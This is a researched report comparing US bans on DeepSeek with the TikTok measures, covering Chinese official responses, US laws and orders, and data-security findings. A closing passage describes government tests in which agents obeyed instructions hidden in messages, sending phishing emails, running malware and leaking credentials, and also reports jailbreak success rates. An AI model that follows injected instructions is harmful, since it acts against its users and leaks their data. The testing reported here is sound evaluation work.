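# Chinese claims that US bans on DeepSeek repeat the TikTok case

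## What Chinese officials and state media said, and the TikTok case they had in mind

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It offers a chatbot app, sells access to its models over the internet, and publishes models for anyone to download. Since January 2025, a number of US government bodies have barred it from their devices and networks. Chinese officials and state media have responded that Washington is treating DeepSeek as it earlier treated the telecoms equipment maker Huawei and the video app TikTok, by calling a successful Chinese company a threat to national security in order to hold it back.

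### DeepSeek's app and its open weights

The dispute began when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 was as powerful as American models and had cost a fraction as much to develop, and Fortune (2025) described widespread fears that China was catching up. Technology stocks fell. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States, according to Northeastern University. TIME suggested that DeepSeek could become a second TikTok case, though unlike TikTok, it was fairly open about sending its users' data to servers in China.

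The name DeepSeek can refer to the company's hosted service or to its open-weight models, and much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means. The hosted service is the company's own app, website and programming interface, and whatever a user types there goes to DeepSeek's servers. An open-weight model is a large file of the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download the file and run the model on their own computers, and the user's text then goes to those computers instead. An American cloud company can run DeepSeek's R1 model in Virginia without sending any user text to Hangzhou. The model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to, including in how it answers questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors.

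TikTok's owner kept the recommendation algorithm private, so a government that blocked the company also blocked the product.

Most of the Chinese statements reached foreign readers through three outlets. Xinhua is the state news agency and answers to China's cabinet. CGTN is the international arm of the state broadcaster. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. None is independent of the party, but they carry different weight. A Xinhua report of a spokesperson's words is close to an official record. A Global Times editorial is often blunter than anything a ministry would publish. The academics quoted in Global Times hold no government office, but the paper chooses which ones to quote. The Singapore institute RSIS (2025) counted both Global Times and Xinhua among the outlets that amplify the message that foreign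 criticism of Chinese technology comes from jealousy rather than real security concerns.

### What happened to TikTok

Beijing-based ByteDance used to own all of TikTok. American officials feared that Chinese law could force ByteDance to help with state intelligence work, and therefore to hand over data on American users or let the government influence what they saw. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, describes what followed.

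In December 2022 Congress passed a government-device ban on TikTok, which barred the app from government phones, computers and networks but did not restrict private use. In *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance*, White House budget director Young (2023) gave agencies 30 days to remove the app and block traffic to it. The ban also covered equipment that contractors used for federal work.

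The divest-or-ban law of April 2024 went much further, barring anyone in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went offline late on January 18. It came back the next day after Donald Trump intervened, according to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025). Trump then gave the company 75 more days to comply and kept extending the deadline through much of 2025. In September he approved a plan for a joint venture, which took over the American app in January 2026.

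Fortune (2025) reported from a company memo that a group of new investors would hold 50 percent of the new venture, including 15 percent each for the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold 30.1 percent, and ByteDance itself 19.9 percent. China Daily's figure of 80.1 percent for “American and global investors” combines the first two groups. ByteDance's share is just under the 20 percent threshold in the 2024 law, which treats a company as under an adversary's control if owners from that country hold at least that much.

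That left the older device ban, which has no such line and no exception for a sale. It covers TikTok and any successor from “an entity owned by ByteDance Limited.” In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel decided that “owned” means holding a controlling stake, and that the new TikTok therefore fell outside the ban. The lawyers conceded that a comparison of the two statutes, taken alone, “could point in either direction.” They relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for the facts about the venture. On August 10 Vought (2026), the current budget director, withdrew the 2023 guidance in *Rescission of M-23-13* and told agencies that TikTok was allowed on government devices again. By then the White House had run its own TikTok account for a year, as NOTUS noted in *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again*.

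Critics of the TikTok bans were scornful. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objected that the 2022 law still stands and still names TikTok, and that Americans never had to download a new app. As a reading of the statute, this is too simple an answer to the lawyers' point about control. It is still awkward that the app on people's phones looked the same before and after, and that the main change was in who held the shares.

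The US Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 (the DHS order) removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. It is dated July 24, 2026, eight days after the legal opinion that readmitted TikTok and 17 days before Vought's memo.

### The Chinese answer to the TikTok measures

Beijing had responded to each step against TikTok, and much of the same wording later reappeared in the dispute over DeepSeek. When the White House set its 30-day deadline in 2023, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked how unsure of itself a superpower must be to fear “a young people's favorite app.” She also accused the US of “over-stretching the concept of national security” and “abusing state power” to hold foreign companies down, according to the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on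 February 28, 2023* (2023).

Her colleague Wang Wenbin took questions on two successive days in March 2024, as the House of Representatives voted on the divest-or-ban bill. On the day of the vote, he said that the US had never found any evidence of a threat from TikTok, that it turned to "hegemonic moves" when it could not win in fair competition, and that the effort would backfire (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on March 13, 2024*, 2024). So China's foreign ministry was already making the complaints about evidence, motive and futility ten months before R1 came out.

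The next day's session, recorded in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on March 14, 2024* (2024), is best known for the phrase “robbers' logic.” An AFP reporter also asked how the American bill differed from China's own blocking of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Wang replied that foreign platforms were welcome in China if they obeyed Chinese law, and that the American treatment of TikTok was completely different because it was bullying. This answer is weak because the American bill also set a legal condition for staying in the market, and Wang did not explain why a condition about ownership should count as robbery when conditions about content do not.

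The same day, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong promised that China would “take all necessary measures” to protect its interests (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Sun and Chen (2025), writing for Tsinghua University's security institute, noted in *What does the TikTok saga reveal about China-US relations?* that officials were already drawing parallels with Huawei and the messaging app WeChat. Chinese officials later added DeepSeek to these comparisons.

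### What they said about DeepSeek in 2025

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, made the earliest and clearest official comparison at a press conference in New York on February 3, 2025. Asked about DeepSeek and US-China cooperation on AI, he said, “From Huawei to TikTok, and now to DeepSeek,” and asked how many more the US wanted to ban. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, used the Chinese wording as its headline, *从华为到TikTok,再到DeepSeek,美国还想禁多少?* (2025). Fu added that the worldwide stir over DeepSeek, and the panic in some quarters, showed that technological containment does not work.

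Americans had made the connection before him. On January 31, Fortune published *From TikTok to DeepSeek* (Xu, 2025), a commentary in which the technology writer Selina Xu argued that America should out-innovate China instead of banning its apps.

On February 6, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the first of the ministry's stock replies. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, had asked about restrictions in South Korea and cited Italy, Australia, India, the US and Japan as further examples. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025* (2025), Guo opposed moves to “overstretch the concept of national security” and did not mention TikTok. He also said that China had never asked and would never ask any company or individual “to collect or store data against laws.”

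Wang had made almost the same promise about TikTok a year earlier, but he was more specific, ruling out requests for data in other countries “in violation of local laws.” Guo did not say whose laws he meant. If Chinese law counts, his promise does not rule out any request that Chinese law permits, and those are the requests that worried American officials in the TikTok case.

Also on February 6, two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. The word “playbook” entered the dispute in their press release, Gottheimer (2025), *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek*: “We've seen China's playbook before with TikTok.” Gottheimer meant a Chinese method of gathering data on Americans. Washington Examiner's *The TikTok playbook is now China’s AI strategy* also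 attributed the playbook to China, but described it as a way of winning market share. Fu, too, said the TikTok case was repeating itself, but he accused Washington of reusing its own method, and he did not use the word “playbook.”

Global Times covered the bill on February 8 in *Containment of China tech will be futile, expert says* (2025). The TikTok comparison appears there only in Fu's line, which the newspaper reprinted. Its main commentator, Li Baiyang, an associate professor of intelligence studies at Nanjing University, attributed the security worries to political bias. LaHood had said the technology race was not one the US “can afford to lose,” and Li read this as a confession that American politicians put their dominance of AI first. A technology commentator, Liu Dingding, called the security arguments “mere pretexts.” He was talking about “some countries' moves” and named Italy's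 ban and Australia's claims about data security, so the phrase is weaker evidence of a Chinese view of the American bans than it looks when quoted alone.

CGTN made the comparison on February 21, 2025, in the headline "Making DeepSeek TikTok again? Think twice." The headline introduces a video about American states that had begun to bar DeepSeek from government devices. The accompanying text does not mention TikTok. It relies on a Bloomberg column that argued DeepSeek's breakthroughs were too big for the US to ban.

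In March Reuters reported that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Mao Ning responded on March 18 by repeating the objection to overstretching the concept of national security, and did not mention TikTok. Li said more in Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025). He said that some American companies were lobbying for a ban, though he named none, and that banning an open-source model would be “more symbolic than practical.” He also asked whether the US would “ban everything built on DeepSeek.” The DHS order later came close to doing that for federal civilian agencies, since it covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's models.

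The Global Times column *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (March 27, 2025) comes closest to a general theory. It argues that every Chinese technical advance brings an American warning about a “China threat,” followed by restrictions. It cites electric cars, batteries and computer chips as precedents, but not TikTok.

### October 2026

The DHS order became public on October 19, 2026, and the Chinese responses came the next day. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reported Mao Ning's reply, which hardly differed from the one she gave in March 2025. In Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of “overstretching the concept of national security” and of “abusing administrative means” to hold Chinese companies down. Mao had used almost the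 same words about TikTok in February 2023. The ministry demanded that the US revoke the measures and again promised “all necessary measures,” but this time only in response to action that “substantively harms China's interests.” It also asked the US to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. The condition and the request may be signs that Beijing did not want a large quarrel over a federal purchasing rule.

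*Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026), a Global Times editorial, makes the comparison in the paper's own voice. It says that Huawei was labeled a "security threat" after building a competitive 5G network, that TikTok was labeled a "surveillance tool" after winning a huge American audience, and that DeepSeek is now being treated the same way. The editorial does not mention how the TikTok case ended. By October 2026 federal employees could use TikTok again, which could mean that the danger was never serious, or that the American objection really was to Chinese control and went away when control changed hands.

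### Four claims

Taken together, the statements make four claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. The method is the same as with TikTok. Fu and the 2026 editorial say this outright and CGTN's headline implies it, while the two ministries only reuse their old phrases. None of them separates the device ban of 2022 from the divest-or-ban law of 2024, although the first concerned government equipment and the second concerned everybody.

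2. The security case has no evidence behind it. The editorial puts this most strongly: the American charges rest on words like “may” and “might,” and DeepSeek “has never been found to pose any of the risks” in the notice. It adds that DeepSeek's models are open to public scrutiny. That is true of the downloadable weights, but it tells a user nothing about what happens to text typed into the company's app.

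3. The purpose is to protect American companies and American dominance. These are really two accusations. Li's first interview and the March column are about a state afraid of losing its lead, whereas his remark about lobbying is about firms that want a competitor gone. LaHood's own words give the first some support, since he asked Congress to “safeguard Americans' data and continue to ensure American leadership in AI.” A legislator can want both, of course, and a protective motive would not make the risk imaginary.

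4. The bans will fail. Fu meant that they will not slow Chinese research. Li meant that nobody can really ban a model which anyone can download. Others meant that Americans will pay for it: in Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted higher AI costs for US agencies and their contractors. Ma also allowed that Washington may be able to block the models inside federal agencies, which is all that a government-device ban sets out to do.

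The last two claims are in tension, because a mostly symbolic ban can't do much for the American companies that supposedly lobbied for it. But Ma argued that procurement bans and congressional investigations raise the compliance costs and political risks for any American company that uses Chinese models, so a rule that binds only the government could still deter private customers.

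## What the bans order, and how they compare with the TikTok measures

Every US ban on DeepSeek in force by October 2026 covered governments' own equipment, networks and suppliers, and none stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek on their own phones. The divest-or-ban law affected private users of TikTok, so the claim that Washington used the same method on both companies can't be entirely right. The claim is more accurate for the older TikTok device bans, because lawmakers copied parts of them almost word for word into the DeepSeek bans.

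### Agency notices and state bans

The earliest bans were short notices to staff. In late January 2025 the US Navy told its people not to use DeepSeek in "any capacity" because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage," according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that the Navy later attributed the message to a general rule on public AI tools, which also covered ChatGPT. The Navy's ban is therefore a poor example of a campaign against a Chinese company, although the mention of the model's origin suggests that China was a consideration.

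NASA barred its staff from using DeepSeek at about the same time. The Pentagon began blocking it after some employees had used it, and the House of Representatives' administrative office told congressional staff not to use it for official work. None of these bodies needed a new law, since each already decides what may run on its own computers. The bans probably had little effect. The Department of Agriculture counted one attempt to reach DeepSeek from its systems, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*.

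Texas was the first state to act. Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from government devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The executive branch led in all three states, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese AI models, according to *U.S. federal and state governments moving quickly to restrict use of DeepSeek* (2025), on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

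The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, contractors from doing so on equipment that the state owns or leases, and everyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. The order cites the same governor's December 2022 ban on TikTok and WeChat on state devices and networks, so in Virginia, at least, the DeepSeek ban was openly a follow-up to the TikTok ban.

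Gottheimer and LaHood, the sponsors of the House bill on DeepSeek, wrote to governors on March 3 to ask for more such bans, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, a Reuters report. The Commerce Department bureaus' ban became public later that month. By October 2026 at least four states had bans: Texas, New York, Tennessee and Virginia. Reuters named the last three as examples in KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. It wrote of “multiple states” and gave no total.

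### What Congress copied, and what it passed

Gottheimer and LaHood's bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, has a Senate counterpart, S.765. The Senate bill's wording is the best evidence for Ambassador Fu's comparison.

The bill, which Congress Docket summarizes under *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from an entity that High-Flyer owns. The bill appears to be adapted from the 2022 TikTok device ban, which defines its scope the same way for ByteDance. Both texts give the White House budget director 60 days to write the rules for removing the apps.

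Neither bill had passed when Congress took up its annual defense act in December 2025. A broader proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, had not become law by then either. It would limit federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Bills still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Congress instead put two DeepSeek provisions into the defense act. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the company's AI from its systems and devices, and barred contractors from using it on Pentagon contracts. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The ban covers any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, and extends to companies that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent.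 The defense secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research, national security testing or counterterrorism.

The other provision, Section 6604, is titled "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). It required the Director of National Intelligence to develop initial standards within 60 days, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

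Section 1532 automatically bans only DeepSeek and High-Flyer. For other AI developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the defense secretary only has to “consider” issuing guidance. Some summaries make the section sound broader. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, for example, describes a general ban on AI systems from those four countries. Beijing therefore has a fair point about DeepSeek being singled out. If the worry is that Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data, it applies equally to Alibaba, which also makes AI models but is not named in Section 1532.

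The law firm Freshfields also saw a pattern, writing in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) that Congress was “following a familiar playbook.” The paper's main example was Section 889 of the 2019 defense act, which banned telecoms equipment associated with Huawei, and it did not mention TikTok. Section 889 was harsher in one respect, because it stopped agencies from contracting with companies that relied on the equipment anywhere in their business, while Section 1532 lets contractors use DeepSeek for their other customers.

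### The DHS order

The defense act left out most of the federal government, including the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture. In July 2026, the DHS order covered these remaining agencies without a new act of Congress.

Its legal basis is FASCSA, the 2018 act on risky suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The homeland security secretary can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the procedure. Because the council may use non-public information, the published reasons for an order may be incomplete.

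Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives a detailed account of the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, which imposes two duties on civilian agencies:

- They must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. This applies to lists of approved products and to online marketplaces as well as to ordinary contracts.
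- They must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems “immediately,” or seek an exception. The removal duty also covers “third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations.”

The coverage of third-party products is the largest departure from the TikTok device ban. Nobody was selling agencies software built on TikTok's algorithm, but many companies can build on DeepSeek's open-weight models. The phrase clearly covers a product that runs R1, but it is less clear whether it covers another company's model trained partly on R1's answers. Agencies may also struggle to find out what their existing software contains, a problem Udinmwen (2026) raised in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

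DHS based most of its stated case on data going to servers in China, though it also wrote that the models themselves might contain malware. The data argument does not apply to a model that runs on an agency's own computers, so the ban on third-party products depends much more on the malware concern.

The order exempts national security systems and systems that hold compartmented intelligence. The defense act narrows this gap because it already restricts DeepSeek across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

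An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product has 60 days to apply in writing. It must give a "compelling justification," such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any other safeguards it could use. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then approves or refuses the request. Until an agency finishes removing DeepSeek products, DHS encourages it to monitor its network traffic and add controls to stop data from leaving its systems.

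The order is dated July 24, but DHS filed the public notice 87 days later, as EconoTimes reported in *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). If the 60-day period for exceptions began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny noted that the notice does not specify how to count the 60 days. Agencies may well have had the order since July, but a company selling them software might not have heard of it until October.

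The delay has a precedent in the first FASCSA order, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, which took effect on July 11, 2025, and became public on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC issues first FASCSA exclusion order* (2025). A federal appeals court later relied on a broad reading of the same act when it backed the Pentagon's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The US government could still have bad reasons for using the act against DeepSeek, but it has not reserved the act for Chinese competitors.

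### The measures side by side

| Measure | Whom it binds | Legal basis | Effect on private users | Forced sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok device ban, 2022 | Federal agencies, and contractors' equipment used for federal work | Act of Congress | None | No |
| TikTok divest-or-ban law, 2024 | App stores and hosting companies | Act of Congress | Loss of the app unless ByteDance gives up control | Yes, or leave the market |
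| Federal agency notices on DeepSeek, 2025 | Each agency's staff | The agency's control of its own computers | None | No |
| State bans on DeepSeek, from 2025 | State staff and devices, and in Virginia also contractors and state wireless networks | Mostly governors' orders and policies | None on their own devices and networks | No |
| Defense act, December 2025 | The Pentagon, its contractors and the intelligence agencies | Act of Congress | None | No |
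| DHS order, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies, and indirectly their suppliers | FASCSA | None | No |

The lack of a forced sale mostly helps DeepSeek, but it also leaves the company without the remedy TikTok had. TikTok returned to government phones because ByteDance gave up control. Section 1532 applies to any AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and a new owner would not change who developed R1. Even if an American company bought DeepSeek, the Pentagon would still need a waiver or a new law to use models developed before the sale.

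### Could the divest-or-ban law reach an AI app?

The April 2024 law names ByteDance and TikTok, but it also lets the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The president must first publish a notice and report to Congress on the threat. After a designation, the owner has 270 days to sell before app stores and hosting companies have to drop the app.

DeepSeek would easily meet some of the TikTok law's conditions. Its headquarters are in China, which is enough to count as adversary control, and such a popular app would pass the threshold of one million monthly users. But Congress wrote the law with social media in mind, and it covers only apps that let people view content generated by other users. Chatbot conversations are normally private, so DeepSeek could argue that the law does not cover its app. A feature for sharing conversations might weaken that argument,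 and a court would have to decide how much sharing is enough. The law looks like a poor fit for a plain chatbot, and a president who wanted to ban one would face less legal risk with a new statute.

Even a successful designation would cover only the hosted service. A forced sale would have almost no effect on models the company has already given away.

### What the rules mean for four people

A Treasury employee may not use DeepSeek's app or website on a work laptop. She also may not use a vendor's document tool that runs on R1 unless the Treasury gets an exception from CISA. She can have TikTok on her work phone again. If she works on classified systems in the Treasury's intelligence office, her use of DeepSeek falls under the defense act rather than the DHS order. She can use both apps on her own phone at home.

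A Texas state employee faces much the same ban on his work phone, but it comes from Governor Abbott. The DHS order does not bind state governments. If Abbott or a successor dropped the state ban, no federal rule described here would replace it for ordinary state work.

The bans affect contractors most. Suppose a company in Ohio downloads R1's weights, runs them on its own servers and sells a tool for searching legal documents. No customer's text goes to China. The company still can't sell the tool to the Treasury or use it in work for the Pentagon, but it can keep selling it to banks.

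A standard clause in federal contracts also bars contractors from supplying or using products from an excluded source in performing a contract, and requires them to check a government website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA enforcement begins*. After the Acronis order, The National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what counts as prohibited “use.” For example, it is unclear whether the term covers a programmer at the Ohio company asking DeepSeek to fix a bug in software meant for the Treasury. A cautious company would tell its programmers to use something else, so a rule about government purchasing can also affect which tools contractors use on their own computers.

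Private users can still use DeepSeek's hosted service or its weights. The DHS order does not stop individuals or private businesses from using DeepSeek, according to the Yonhap report in The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). As of June 2026, Washington had held off adding DeepSeek to the trade blacklist, a separate measure, according to Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). The only restriction on private users is a minor one in Virginia, where the governor's order bars visitors from opening DeepSeek over a state agency's wireless network.

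### The false report of a nationwide ban

Some Chinese social media users believed that the US had gone much further. On February 5, 2025, a post on the Chinese platform Weibo said that the US had banned downloads of DeepSeek, “with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.” It included an image of a Sina Finance article which said that Congress had already passed a comprehensive ban on Chinese AI models. At that point, the only bans were one state's order and a handful of agency notices, and Gottheimer and LaHood had not yet introduced their bill.

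Radio Free Asia, an outlet funded by the US government, rated the claim false in *Has the US imposed nation-wide ban on DeepSeek?* (2025). It traced the Sina article to a bill that Senator Josh Hawley had introduced in January. Neither chamber had passed the bill, and it did not name DeepSeek. Radio Free Asia mistakenly calls Hawley a senator from Iowa, but he represents Missouri. The 20-year figure probably came from the penalties in US export-control law.

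Hawley proposed a bill that, according to Radio Free Asia, would have stopped American companies from supporting Chinese AI research or buying any AI technology developed in China. This went further than the divest-or-ban law, which gave ByteDance the option of selling TikTok.

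## What tests and regulators found about DeepSeek's handling of data

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms one of the risks that DHS listed, and security researchers and a South Korean regulator found others. Taken literally, then, Global Times was wrong to write in its October 2026 editorial that DeepSeek "has never been found to pose any of the risks" on the DHS list. But nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek's models contain malware or that Chinese officials have read an American's prompts, which are the most serious dangers that DHS raised.

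The editorial is also only partly right that every charge relies on "may" or "might". DHS wrote that DeepSeek "may" fingerprint its users and that their prompts "may" carry sensitive data to China, as quoted by Woollacott (2026) in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. But it stated without hedging that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that creating an account hands over personal information. The newspaper also added its own hedge, writing that the model "could pose" multiple threat vectors, whereas the allegation in the notice is that the models "present" them, as Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*.

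### The privacy policy and Chinese law

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy says its hosted service stores user data in China, and that its terms of service place the service under mainland Chinese law. The version of the policy in force when R1 came out listed the rhythm of a user's typing among the data collected, along with prompts and uploaded files.

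Two Chinese laws matter most here. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies seek data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The authorities must first follow "strict" approval procedures, but the article does not require a court's permission. A company that received such a request probably could not tell its users.

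Lawyers have argued over how far these laws reach abroad. The question mattered for TikTok, which kept much of its American data outside China, and for Huawei, whose customers run its equipment in their own countries. It hardly matters for DeepSeek's hosted service, because the company and its servers are in China.

Beijing's promise never to ask for data unlawfully does not rule out requests under either law, since those would be lawful in China. A better reply would be that Washington has similar powers. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government secretly compel American companies to hand over foreigners' messages. A court reviews the program every year and companies can challenge orders, which is a real difference, though it may not reassure foreign users much. The comparison is irrelevant to an American agency, which only has to decide whether a foreign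 government should be able to access its employees' prompts.

All this establishes a power to obtain the data. It does not establish that anyone has used the power.

### What researchers found in the website, the app and the servers

Three security companies examined DeepSeek's hosted service within about a week and a half of each other in early 2025.

In late January, Wiz, a cloud security company, found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz contacted the company, but Wiz could not tell whether anyone else had found it first. The discovery is good evidence of carelessness at a young company whose app had just become very popular, but it has no particular connection with the Chinese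 state.

Feroot, a Canadian company, decoded a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's login page. The script contained links to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators had barred from the American market in 2019. Other experts checked the work for the Associated Press and confirmed that the code was there. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they couldn't rule out that it happened for some users.

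People who repeat Feroot's finding often leave out that no transfer was observed. The CSIS article, for example, mentions the code and China Mobile's ties to the Chinese military, but not this qualification. It also quotes another company, SecurityScorecard, on "undisclosed data transmissions to Chinese state-linked entities" without naming the entities or specifying what data they received. If confirmed, this would be a more serious finding than Feroot's.

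NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek had switched off a protection in its iPhone app that normally stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. The app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so anyone controlling a Wi-Fi network along the way could read or alter it. When the app did encrypt data, it sometimes used an outdated method with a key written into the app itself, where others could find it. NowSecure also saw data going to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance.

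DHS relied on NowSecure's research when it wrote that the app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities." The order's footnotes cite NowSecure, according to Bot Mutiny. Virginia had used similar evidence much earlier, in an order of February 11, 2025 that mentioned studies that found unencrypted transmission and weak defenses against misuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The editorial is therefore wrong about the app.

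The NowSecure test has limits as a basis for the DHS order. It was more than 17 months old on the order's date, and a developer can fix flaws like these with an update. The flaws also look more like the result of haste than of espionage, since a Chinese agency that wanted the data could ask DeepSeek for it in Hangzhou without needing a badly encrypted app.

### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

Regulators could do something that outside researchers could not, which was to put questions to DeepSeek and penalize it for bad answers.

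In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this reply wholly inadequate, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. The order is evidence that DeepSeek would not accept the authority of a European regulator, but it provides little evidence of what DeepSeek was doing with the data.

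South Korea's government restricted DeepSeek on its own computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Separately, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began examining the app, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads there. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It had also sent the text of prompts and information about users' devices to Volcano Engine.

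DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve the app's security and user experience, and that the firm was legally separate from ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending it the prompts on April 10. It also revised its privacy policy for Korean users and let people keep their prompts out of training. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

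The South Korean commission's finding that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine is the strongest official finding against the company, because the commission identified a specific transfer and DeepSeek stopped it. The transfer fits DHS's warning that prompts might reach parties in China with whom users had never agreed to share them. But Volcano Engine is a commercial cloud provider, and companies everywhere send data to cloud providers. The commission faulted DeepSeek for not telling users or getting their consent. It did not report that any Chinese government body had received the prompts.

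Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was safe from Chinese authorities. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will have protection comparable to Europe's, so Kamp did not have to prove that the authorities had taken any data, and she did not claim that they had. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet that standard, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores, and the company did none of these. In June she reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, which had to review it but could decide for themselves whether to remove it.

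All three regulators applied privacy law to their own residents' data. None decided whether DeepSeek threatened national security, so their findings don't automatically support a ban on those grounds, but they do make it harder to dismiss the data concerns as an American invention.

### Tests of the models

The US government's main tests of DeepSeek examined the downloadable models, not the hosted service. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests and published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

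The most relevant result concerns agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message the agent will read, and a poorly defended agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

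CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This matters less for government users because a Treasury employee is unlikely to ask for help with a cyberattack. Anyone who wants that help can download DeepSeek's models regardless of what the Treasury does.

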